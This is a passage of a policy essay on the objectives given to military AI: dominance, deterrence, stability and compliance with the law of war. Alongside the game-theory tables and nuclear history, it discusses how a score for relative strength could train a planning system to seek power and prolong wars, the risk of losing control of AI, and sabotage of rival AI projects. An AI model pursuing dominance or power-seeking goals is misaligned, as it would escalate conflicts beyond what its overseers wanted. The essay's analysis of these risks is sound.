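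The memorandum also lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers", and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary, objects that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Treating testing as a possible blocker also weakens the judgement about risk, because testing is how the department would find out how imperfectly a given system is aligned.

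Hegseth took the strategy further on 30 September 2026, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across all the services. The command is due to be established on 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). US Southern Command already had a smaller body of the same name, announced in April in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (U.S. Southern Command, 2026). The Pentagon has asked for 74 billion dollars for drone and counter-drone technology, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal.

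The best argument for the command is that it could help win battles. The *Marks opening statement* to the Senate Armed Services Committee describes how Russia created a specialised drone command that hunts artillery and supply hubs behind Ukrainian lines, and wears down its enemy in a way that its conventional forces could not. The American command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the attack cost. But Hegseth also wants "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come", and commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, to that end. Russia's experience is a reason to organise drones well, but hardly evidence that a country needs to stay ahead of everyone else for decades.

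### How a state's aim can become a system's

A state can seek dominance using machines that don't have dominance as an objective. A shipboard gun that shoots down missiles contributes to naval superiority, but its task ends when the missile is destroyed. A system has dominance as its own objective if it ranks options by how far ahead of rivals they would put its side.

Developers could produce such a system unintentionally. Suppose they train a planning system in simulated wars and need a score for each one. Relative strength at the end, meaning own strength minus enemy strength, is easy to compute. The figures below are invented.

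| Option | Own strength | Enemy strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a truce now | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Fight for two more weeks | 70 | 20 | 50 |

Training on this score would teach the system to keep fighting even after the enemy had conceded everything the government went to war for, and the system's own side would lose another 20 points of strength. One of the January projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and feed the results into development. The memorandum doesn't indicate that Ender's Foundry uses a score like this one, but its developers will have to choose some score.

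Performance measures can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a department is comparing two targeting assistants. One prompts an officer to consider whether each strike still serves the campaign's aim and takes 12 minutes per target, while the other omits this prompt and takes four. If funding depends on cycle time, the department will keep the faster one. After a few rounds, none of its systems will include the prompt, although nobody decided to remove it. People adapt to the measure too. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the RUSI think tank, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure "to create targets more quickly".

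Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that systems built to prevail over a powerful adversary have strong incentives to seek power, and that their designers have reasons to encourage this. A habit of gathering resources and blocking opponents is useful to an army as long as the system applies it only to the enemy. It is uncertain how far such a habit would spread from war games to other tasks. But dominance is an especially bad objective for a system that might take it too far because, unlike holding a border, it has no point at which the system has done enough.

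### Chinese aims

Chinese diplomats reject dominance as a goal in nearly the same words Americans use to endorse it. In its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks states to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" and says they must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. The ministry repeats the request in a later text and adds that states should prevent an arms race. In 2026 the defence spokesman Jiang Bin made the same objection to American policy, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*.

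Chinese officers write more about winning. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), Zhang and Meng (2026) present AI's effect on how commanders think as important for gaining the initiative in future wars. They want AI to list the possible plans quickly and rate each by its current odds of success and its cost. The commander would then pick the most adaptable plan, because the battlefield changes too fast for anyone to find the best one.

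Zhang and Meng leave strategic judgement and the weighing of values to people, and calculation to machines. PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) similarly reserves value judgements and final responsibility for humans. These roles are not fully separate, because whoever decides how heavily a civilian death counts against a plan has done part of the weighing before the commander sees the list of plans.

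*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) says the PLA's most ambitious long-term goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century, which could mean anything from parity to a large lead. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* quotes a Chinese general, Liu Guozhi, calling military AI a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

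None of this strictly contradicts what the diplomats said, because a state can gain a great deal of military advantage before that advantage becomes "absolute". But American planners can't safely rely on the milder reading of Chinese texts, nor can Chinese planners safely rely on a mild reading of "Military AI Dominance".

### The race

Arguments for dominance usually combine four claims: rivals will build these systems anyway, superiority deters attack, a quick victory costs fewer lives, and the leading state has better values than its rivals.

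The claim about rivals has the most evidence. Russia is already using drones that appear to choose their own targets. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a PLA Daily commentary on the war called it "inevitable" that China's forces would embrace AI. Another PLA Daily article, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that militarily useful technology changes warfare almost by force, often against the will of commanders. The American memorandum similarly states that "speed wins". So each side treats the other's programme as something it must prepare for and can't influence.

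If rivals are building military AI, a state has good reason to avoid falling behind. This argument supports seeking parity, but it supports seeking dominance only if being first brings a decisive advantage.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The argument's supporters think that AGI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough to take control of everyone else. The table shows how good each outcome is for one state. The revised figures reflect Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections.

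| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 (revised to 3) | 2 (revised to 1) |

On the original figures, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which each state arms for its own safety, frightens the other into arming too, and ends up less safe.

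Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of both sides racing because it would leave less time for safety research and make nuclear war more likely. For example, AI might locate nuclear submarines, tempting the state that found them to strike first. They lower the value of one side racing alone because its lead may not be decisive. A rival could steal the leader's model or stay only slightly behind, and a slight lead may not be enough for dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

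But even on the revised figures, racing never does worse than holding back. Both are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. Their case therefore relies on their further point that a state's choice affects its rival's. Suppose that racing makes the rival certain to race, so racing is worth 1. If the state holds back, the rival still races with probability *q*, so holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *q*). Holding back is then better whenever *q* is below two-thirds, or below one-third on the original figures. These thresholds are only illustrations, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean only the order of their numbers to be taken seriously. The choice depends mainly on how likely a rival is to race against a state that doesn't.

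In 2025 they thought that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Six months later the Pentagon announced a race, though in military AI generally rather than AGI. Some evidence suggests that China is responding to American actions. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) finds that Chinese military researchers took the American campaign as a reason to keep investing in AI and drones. The security dilemma predicts this response, but much of the researchers' work predates the war, so China might have made the same investments anyway.

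Supporters of racing can reply that restraint is reckless if nobody can inspect the rival's laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium for this reason, and add that militaries want the very capabilities it would forbid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that states could agree on inspections and severe sanctions, but they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. The choice between racing and restraint is easier for drones and targeting software, because a state that falls a year behind in those can usually catch up. The value of holding back is therefore unlikely to be as low as zero.

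### Superiority and sabotage

An enemy that expects to lose has a good reason not to attack, but expecting to be helpless next year gives it a reason to attack now. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

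They build an argument against seeking a monopoly from this. It concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks:

1. If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, it threatens its rivals' survival. If it builds superintelligence and loses control, it threatens everyone's.
2. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case.
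3. They have the means. Spies can tamper with training data, hackers can attack a data centre's cooling system, and as a last resort missiles can destroy the building.
4. States that understand this won't dare to make an open bid for monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. They argue that burying a data centre wouldn't solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

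*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence by sabotage would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was able to sabotage them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would last. Better algorithms may make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs no obvious target. Better computer security could leave missiles as the only option, and a government might then fire them at a data centre it had wrongly identified as the dangerous one.

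The 2026 war supports the third step, at least in wartime. Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) reports that Iran struck AI infrastructure in the Gulf states. Breaking Defense reports that writers at China's National Defense University now count data centres among operationally significant targets. It is much less clear that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone in peacetime, since it did not deter Hegseth from promising decades of dominance.

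The argument also mostly doesn't apply to ordinary military competition. A larger fleet of cheap drones doesn't threaten China's nuclear missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the pursuit of a strategic monopoly, but they want states to secure their drone supplies and to use AI in command and in cyberattacks. However, a rival may not be able to tell whether a state is seeking an ordinary military advantage or a monopoly. For example, software that tracks submarines for a conventional naval war would also help to find the ones that carry nuclear missiles.

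A race for monopoly could also lead officials to accept greater risks. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders who dread defeat might accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of their AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. The Pentagon's sentence about imperfect alignment concerns far less dangerous systems, but it could lead officials to reason in a similar way.

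### Speed and quick victories

The claim that a quick victory saves lives depends on speed bringing victory and on a shorter war killing fewer people. Many people believe that speed brings victory. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Annett expects differences in the capability and speed of decision-making to be decisive. Walzer's reply to von Moltke concerns whether a shorter war kills fewer people.

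The Iran war was a good test of dominance as an objective, because Maven had given US forces an enormous advantage in speed. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but Iran kept fighting. *미국-이란 전쟁 분석*, an analysis by the South Korean defence institute KIDA, concludes that Iran offset the American lead in AI with dispersed command and swarms of cheap drones, at a cost ratio of 600 to 1. It also concludes that killing a country's leaders with precise strikes is not the same as winning the war. The war also hurt countries that weren't fighting. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, South Korea's main share index fell by a record 12 per cent in a day.

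Simple arithmetic helps explain why speed mattered less than expected. Suppose that finding and approving targets accounts for 10 days of a 100-day war. Software that does this ten times faster saves nine days. The other 90 depend on things like factories, supply ships and how much the enemy will endure, which faster targeting barely affects.

Speed also depends on slow work done beforehand. Kuang Lasheng, a Chinese military researcher whom Breaking Defense cites, argues that the American systems were fast because people had spent years gathering intelligence and rehearsing, and that a powerful algorithm is worth little if its information is unreliable or out of date. Howard (2026), in *How AI is shaping the war in Iran*, sets the precise strike on Khamenei beside the mistaken one on the Minab school. Nor does inventing a weapon first guarantee much. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Britain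 introduced the tank in the First World War but that Germany made better use of it in the Second. (Germany lost that war as well.)

Defenders of speed can fairly answer that one war is a small sample and that this war might have been longer and bloodier without AI, though that can't be tested. Speed clearly saves lives in some missions, such as missile defense. The Pentagon's strategy treats cycle time as a "decisive" variable, but the evidence that speed wins wars is weak.

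### Whose dominance?

Many people who dislike dominance in general would still prefer that a democracy had it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. The comparison is persuasive, because if one state were certain to dominate all the others, most people would want it to be one with elections, courts and a free press.

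However, the argument assumes that some state must dominate. If none has to, the leading state's values would have to be good enough to trust when nobody outside it could resist, not just better than its rival's.

A more demanding version makes dominance conditional on democracy, including democratic practices inside the armed forces. Free states have traditionally relied on soldiers who needed a reason to fight and could refuse a criminal order. Autonomous weapons don't need a reason to fight, so they remove a military strength of democracies and a check on their rulers. On this view, democracies should get ahead in military AI but restore that check. Outsiders could challenge the data and models, systems would warn of unlawful orders, and designers would favour defensive uses.

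Conditions like these take time, and the January strategy treats some of those already in place as obstacles. Supporters of the democratic version reply that people with different backgrounds notice different faults, so open argument eventually produces better weapons. That may well be true, but a department that judges its projects every month by how fast they deploy is unlikely to wait for the benefit. The democratic version would require a different strategy from the one that the largest democracy with such an aim is following, so it gives that strategy little support.

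Military dominance through AI could also concentrate power within the leading state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of aligned AGI as a separate danger from loss of control. If a system reliably does what its controllers want, a small group that gains control of it can use it to dominate everyone else, including fellow citizens. A general who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, but might need only the passwords to take over an autonomous force. Better alignment doesn't reduce this danger and could increase it.

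Americans can point to Congress, the courts and elections as protection. The new command needs legislation, but the Pentagon's memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, says the defence secretary can delegate "available authorities" if Congress does not act. The January strategy also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", which limits suppliers' power to object. "Decades" of dominance would span at least five presidential terms, so anyone who supports it because of a government's values also has to trust the values of leaders who have not yet been elected.

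Fear of an authoritarian monopoly is a strong reason to prevent one. A democracy can prevent it by staying strong enough that no rival could subdue it, which is a much smaller aim than military dominance.

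## Deterrence and stability as the objective

Two hostile governments could in principle both give their AI systems the objective of preventing war, because both can be safe from attack, whereas they can't both dominate. Deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. For example, if an attack would gain something worth 10 and retaliation would do damage worth 50, the attacker expects a net loss once it puts the chance of retaliation above one in five. Stability is the wider aim of keeping crises from becoming wars and limited wars from escalating (growing in intensity or scope). *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) defines stability between nuclear powers narrowly, as no state having an incentive to attempt a first strike that would disarm its rival, and broadly, as nuclear-armed states not fighting each other at all.

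Suppose an AI system finds a way to destroy nine-tenths of a rival's nuclear missiles before they can be launched. A system built to win would rate this as a great advantage, but one built for stability would rate it as a danger because it could tempt the rival to strike first.

Deterrence differs from harm minimisation as an objective when it relies on threats of punishment, as nuclear deterrence mostly does. Retaliating after an attack kills more people and brings nobody back, so a system that minimises harm from that moment on would not retaliate, whereas a deterrent has to be ready to. Deterrence can also work by denial, where the defender threatens to make the attack fail, for instance with air defences that would shoot down the bombers. A harm-minimising system could carry out that kind of threat, because firing would save lives.

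Deterrence is also hard to score. When a year passes without an attack, nobody can tell whether the threat of retaliation prevented one or nobody was planning one. A score based only on the absence of war would reward surrender, as would a count of deaths if the invasion were bloodless, so the objective also has to include whatever the state refuses to give up.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

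*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains how giving up a choice can be an advantage. In its example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet, if someone can cancel it, or if the seller has already made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalls repeatedly seeing this idea applied in foreign-aid and military negotiations after the Second World War.

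Threats of war can work in the same way. A state that threatens massive retaliation for a small encroachment would hurt itself by carrying out the threat, and would have no reason to do so once the encroachment had happened. But it may have good reason to commit itself beforehand, because it won't have to carry out the threat if the threat works. Schelling writes that "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

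An example with invented figures shows when such a threat saves lives. An attack would kill 10,000 people, and retaliation would kill 50,000 more. Without a threat, there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack, so the expected toll is 5,000 deaths. With a binding threat, any attack leads to 60,000 deaths, so the expected toll is lower only if the chance of an attack falls below one in twelve. Cutting the chance to 2 per cent saves 3,800 lives on average, while cutting it only to 20 per cent adds 7,000 deaths.

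A harm-minimising system could recommend making the threat on these grounds. But if it can decide again after the attack, it won't retaliate, and a rival who knows this has no reason to fear retaliation. Reputation might give the system a reason to retaliate, since Schelling notes that carrying out one threat makes later ones more credible. That reason is much weaker after a nuclear war, which might leave few later crises. So a government that relies on punishment needs a system that either can't reconsider or has some objective other than minimising harm. Many people would object to this even if it reduced expected harm, because the retaliation would kill 50,000 people, most of whom had no part in the attack, for no further benefit.

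### A crisis game

Suppose two states have sent warships to the same strait, and each has an AI system that decides whether to hold its position or yield. Real governments would put a person between the system and the ships. In each pair of invented numbers, the first is the result for one's own state and the second is the rival's.

| Own system | Rival yields | Rival holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
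| Holds | 2, −2 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out that a player can't avoid the game if the other insists, because refusing to play has the same result as swerving.

A system that maximises its lead ranks its options by its own result minus the rival's. If the rival yields, holding gives a lead of 4 and yielding gives 0. If the rival holds, holding gives 0 and yielding gives −4. The system does better by holding in both cases, so it always holds. A war that lowers both sides' results by 10 leaves the lead unchanged, so the system ranks it as no worse than peace.

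A system that minimises total harm adds the two states' results. If the rival holds, yielding gives a total of 0 and holding gives −20, so it yields. If the rival yields, both choices total 0, so any chance that the rival will hold makes yielding better. A harm minimiser therefore always yields. When it meets a lead-maximiser, there is no war, and its own state loses 2. When two lead-maximisers meet, they fight, and each state loses 10, although either could have limited its loss to 2 by yielding.

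Most governments would probably want something in between, a system that maximises its own state's result. If the rival holds with probability *p*, holding is worth 2 − 12*p* on average and yielding is worth −2*p*, so holding is better when *p* is below one in five. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) describes the three equilibria of such a game, the outcomes in which neither player gains by changing course alone. In two of them, one side holds and the other yields. In the third, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each would hold one time in five, and they would fight in one crisis out of 25. If each side lost 100 in a war instead of 10, each would hold only one time in 50, and they would fight in one crisis out of 2,500. This is roughly the argument that nuclear weapons prevent war by making it unbearable, though one in 2,500 is still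 a high risk if the war would destroy both countries.

### Choosing the machine's objective

Governments have to choose these systems before a crisis begins. Suppose two governments can each install either a harm-minimiser or a lead-maximiser. If both install harm-minimisers, each gets 0. If both install lead-maximisers, each gets −10. If they choose differently, the government with the lead-maximiser gets 2 and the other gets −2. These are the same payoffs as before, so the choice of objective is also a game of chicken.

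The best reply to a rival's harm minimiser is a lead-maximiser, which gets 2 instead of 0, and the best reply to a lead-maximiser is a harm minimiser, which loses 2 instead of 10. Building military AI that always minimises harm, though it sounds humane, therefore gives a rival a reason to build a lead-maximiser. Nor must everyone build aggressive systems because rivals will. Racing is the better choice only against a rival that gives way, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is better whatever the rival does.

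A government that hates war could still gain from using a machine whose objectives give no weight to avoiding it. Schelling described how negotiators can benefit from bringing in an agent whose incentives differ from their own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over an accident more effectively than a private driver can, because the company has a reputation to protect in later claims. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)* reports experiments outside war in which people handed their decisions to software agents. Doing so seems to have worked as a commitment, because it kept them from changing course midway in an emotional response to what others did. The experiments found benefits from this, but in a military crisis, changing course midway may be what prevents a war.

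A government gains the advantage if it is the first to show its rival that it has installed an aggressive system it can't easily change. If both install one before either knows about the other's, neither can easily back down. Schelling gives the example of two bargainers who make binding offers by post. If each signs a letter before the other's arrives, there is no deal. Military procurement is similar, since a secret programme may be years old by the time foreign intelligence services discover it.

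### Yielding only to restrained rivals

A third choice is a conditional system, which yields to a restrained system but not to a lead-maximiser. Two conditional systems treat each other as restrained. The table shows the result for the government whose system is listed on the left.

| Own system | Against a harm minimiser | Against a lead-maximiser | Against a conditional system |
|---|---|---|---|
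| Harm minimiser | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Lead-maximiser | 2 | −10 | −10 |
| Conditional | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A government that faces a conditional system gets 0 by being restrained and −10 by installing a lead-maximiser, so it no longer gains from aggression. But once the rival has made its choice, a harm minimiser never does worse than a conditional system, and it does much better against a lead-maximiser. The conditional system is worth having only because it influences the rival's choice. Its owner will always be tempted to replace it quietly with a gentler system, and a rival that suspects this may still gamble on aggression.

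An AI system can deter a rival only if the rival can see its objective. Ethik und Militär's *Digital Escalation Potential* discusses AI models that escalated simulated crises for no comprehensible reason, and argues that no one can form a counter-strategy against a system without a predictable pattern. If a system's response depends on what the rival does but looks unpredictable, the rival cannot tell which acts to avoid. If the system only looks gentle, an enemy may take its restraint for weakness and press harder.

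An AI system's objective is hard to verify because a few sentences in a system prompt can reverse it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the copy of a program they examine may not be the one in use, and its owner could change the instructions an hour after they leave. A thorough inspection would also show the rival how to beat the system. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that President Trump and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Even if both sides keep the promise, neither will know what the other's systems pursue, since a human can approve advice from a system designed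 to maximise its own side's lead.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful about agreements on AI than most writers are about agreements on missiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement on AI could stay relevant for years. Much of the technology is also commercial, and its testing standards are already partly public. Both facts would help governments agree on how to test a system, but probably not verify which system a rival is using.

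A conditional system also has to judge its rival correctly. Suppose two such systems face each other, each mistakes the other for an aggressor in 1 per cent of crises, and a mistaken hold provokes the other into holding too. About 2 per cent of crises would then end in a war neither government wanted. Over 20 crises, the chance of at least one such war would be about a third.

Failing to notice a real aggressor does less damage. If a lead-maximiser escapes detection with probability *m*, it gets 2 when it succeeds and −10 when it doesn't, so it averages 12*m* − 10. This beats the 0 it would get from restraint only if *m* is above five-sixths. On these numbers, the designers should give the rival the benefit of the doubt. A clever rival could exploit that with a series of small encroachments, each too ambiguous to count as aggression.

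The Soviet Union once built a computer program, VRYAN, that resembled the judging part of such a system. It assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe it in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their study. VRYAN's operators fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. The error rate of a conditional system depends on its owner's suspicions as well as its software.

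### Whether automated threats are more credible

By Schelling's argument, a machine could make a nuclear threat more believable. A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over a small country may well back down, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A computer won't take that into account unless somebody has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom.

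The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

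| Study | Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat | Belief that Russia would use them by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent without automation | More than 13 points higher |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
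| October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament | About 39 per cent in both versions | About 9 points less support for defying it | No significant difference |

In the first study, people read that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second study left that out because a real system might allow someone to override the computer. In the two public studies, each person read only one version. The politicians read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

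The politicians were no more likely to believe the automated threat, but they were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, because nobody can bargain with a computer, the politicians may have felt less sure of their own estimate and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters if the reason was an unprecedented machine.

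Even with automation, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first study supported defying the threat. The experiments also leave out the hardest part of Schelling's argument. Participants were told that the system was definitely on, but a real government would have to prove this to an enemy with every reason to doubt it. Only one side in the scenario has automated anything, while the game suggests that the danger is greatest when both have.

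An automated threat may also have drawbacks for the country that makes it. Schwartz and Horowitz report that it made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague threat did. Neither effect was significant when the comparison was with an explicit threat under human control. A leader who has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore see little further drawback in automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend doing so, and they warn that an aggressor could, as Russia does in their scenario.

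### Automated retaliation and false alarms

The nearest thing to a real case is the Soviet "Dead Hand", or Perimeter, which may still exist in some form. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The system was only partly automatic, since that officer still had to act.

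In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to respond to an attack, and an enemy might hope to kill the president and cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. Assured retaliation would remove that hope. It could also let leaders wait when a warning is uncertain, because they would not need to launch before losing the ability to do so. This is a serious argument for a system that responds only to actual nuclear explosions, but a poor one for a system that responds to warnings of an attack.

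On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. A machine programmed to launch on warning would have launched in response to the false alarm.

Real attacks are so rare that most alarms could be false even with much better software. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. There would be 100 false alarms for each real attack, so about 99 per cent of alarms would be false. AI that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would still leave ten for each real attack.

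Schelling's remark about certain fulfilment therefore holds only if nothing but an attack can trigger the threat. Suppose an automated system halves the yearly risk of a deliberate attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It makes war less likely only if it launches by mistake less than once every 2,000 years on average, and nobody can test it for that long. The system would also have very little data on nuclear war to learn from. In Schelling's later idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance", a state frightens its rival by deliberately raising the risk of disaster. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* makes a similar objection to this idea, which is that such a threat really does leave the outcome to chance.

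Automated systems can act too quickly for people to correct a mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city in a nuclear strike could not be reversed. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI actions that would lead towards nuclear use, along with regular reports and independent audits. Firebreaks limit what a system can do without setting its objectives, so they would be useful even to governments that disagree about those objectives. However, a firebreak that halts a system in a crisis also weakens any threat that depends on the system not stopping.

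Few people now defend fully automatic launch. A speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* thought AI was suitable for nearly all of nuclear command and control, except releasing weapons without human supervision. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Perry World House finds that governments have yet to formally renounce letting AI make launch decisions.

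Kimball and NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation, both argue that a human decision may not be enough. If software assesses the warning and ranks the responses, and a president has six minutes to choose one, the president might follow the software as readily as the pilots followed their faulty flight plans. Petrov had a reason to doubt his computer, but a later officer whose system had been right for 20 years might not have one.

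### Whose peace

Making stability the objective tends to favour whoever already holds the territory. If Russia threatened to invade Estonia, a system advising NATO on keeping the peace would recommend deterring Russia. Once Russian troops had taken the country, the same system might recommend leaving them there, because a counter-attack could start a nuclear war. In 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the loss of territory. The attempt failed, but a system whose only objective was stability might have advised India to accept the loss.

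A designer could prevent this by defining stability by internationally recognised borders instead of current troop positions. This deals with sudden land grabs, but not with older injustices, such as a border that leaves a people under a government that oppresses them. The crisis game gives both sides a score of 0 if both yield, which is right only if the existing order harms neither side. If one side loses 3 a year under that order, it loses 12 over four years of peace, more than the 10 it would lose in a war.

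The usual reply is that a nuclear war would be worse than almost any unjust peace, and that people who survive can still change an unjust order by other means. This is convincing for wars between nuclear powers, but much less so for a country that a nuclear power attacks. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", while Putin's war in Ukraine went on. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three leaders announced no arms-control commitments. Stability between the great powers may have made Ukraine's position worse, since Russian nuclear threats may have helped keep NATO from intervening more directly.

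Ethik und Militär raises the possibility that a rational AI could lead warring states into a peace that people did not want. Many Ukrainians would recognise this problem, since continuing to fight endangers them and destabilises everyone else. A system that ranks options by stability would count both effects against fighting on and give no weight to what they are fighting for.

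## Compliance with the law of war as the standard

Harm minimisation, dominance and stability each require somebody to answer a disputed question, such as whose lives count most or which borders deserve defending. Compliance with the law of war seems to avoid this, because governments have already agreed on the rules. Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and the rules bind both sides equally, whoever started the war. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) gives a practical reason for this equality: if the rules favoured the side with the just cause, states would argue over which side that was, obey the rules less and cause more suffering. Russian and Ukrainian engineers could therefore, in principle, write the same prohibitions into their targeting software.

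There is less agreement on the details. The United States, for example, never joined the 1977 protocol that sets out distinction, proportionality and precautions. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, lawyers widely regard the protocol's main targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

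### A limit without an aim

The law of war limits how a military may fight but doesn't set its objective. Suppose a staff has 50 possible targets and its lawyers find that 30 are lawful. A government that wants lasting superiority might attack all 30, while one that wants to bring its enemy to the negotiating table might attack three. Both would comply with the law. "Comply with the law" can't be an AI system's only instruction, because the system could also comply by doing nothing.

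The law does rank options in one situation. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the 1977 protocol requires attackers to choose the one that endangers civilians least. But planners must first decide what counts as an advantage, which depends on what they are trying to achieve.

### Permission and restraint

Many critics of autonomous weapons worry that the weapons will break the law. Shany and Shereshevsky, who are legal scholars, worry about weapons that follow it to the letter. Their argument runs roughly like this:

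1. Suppose autonomous weapons obey the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better.
2. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets, but never requires them to.
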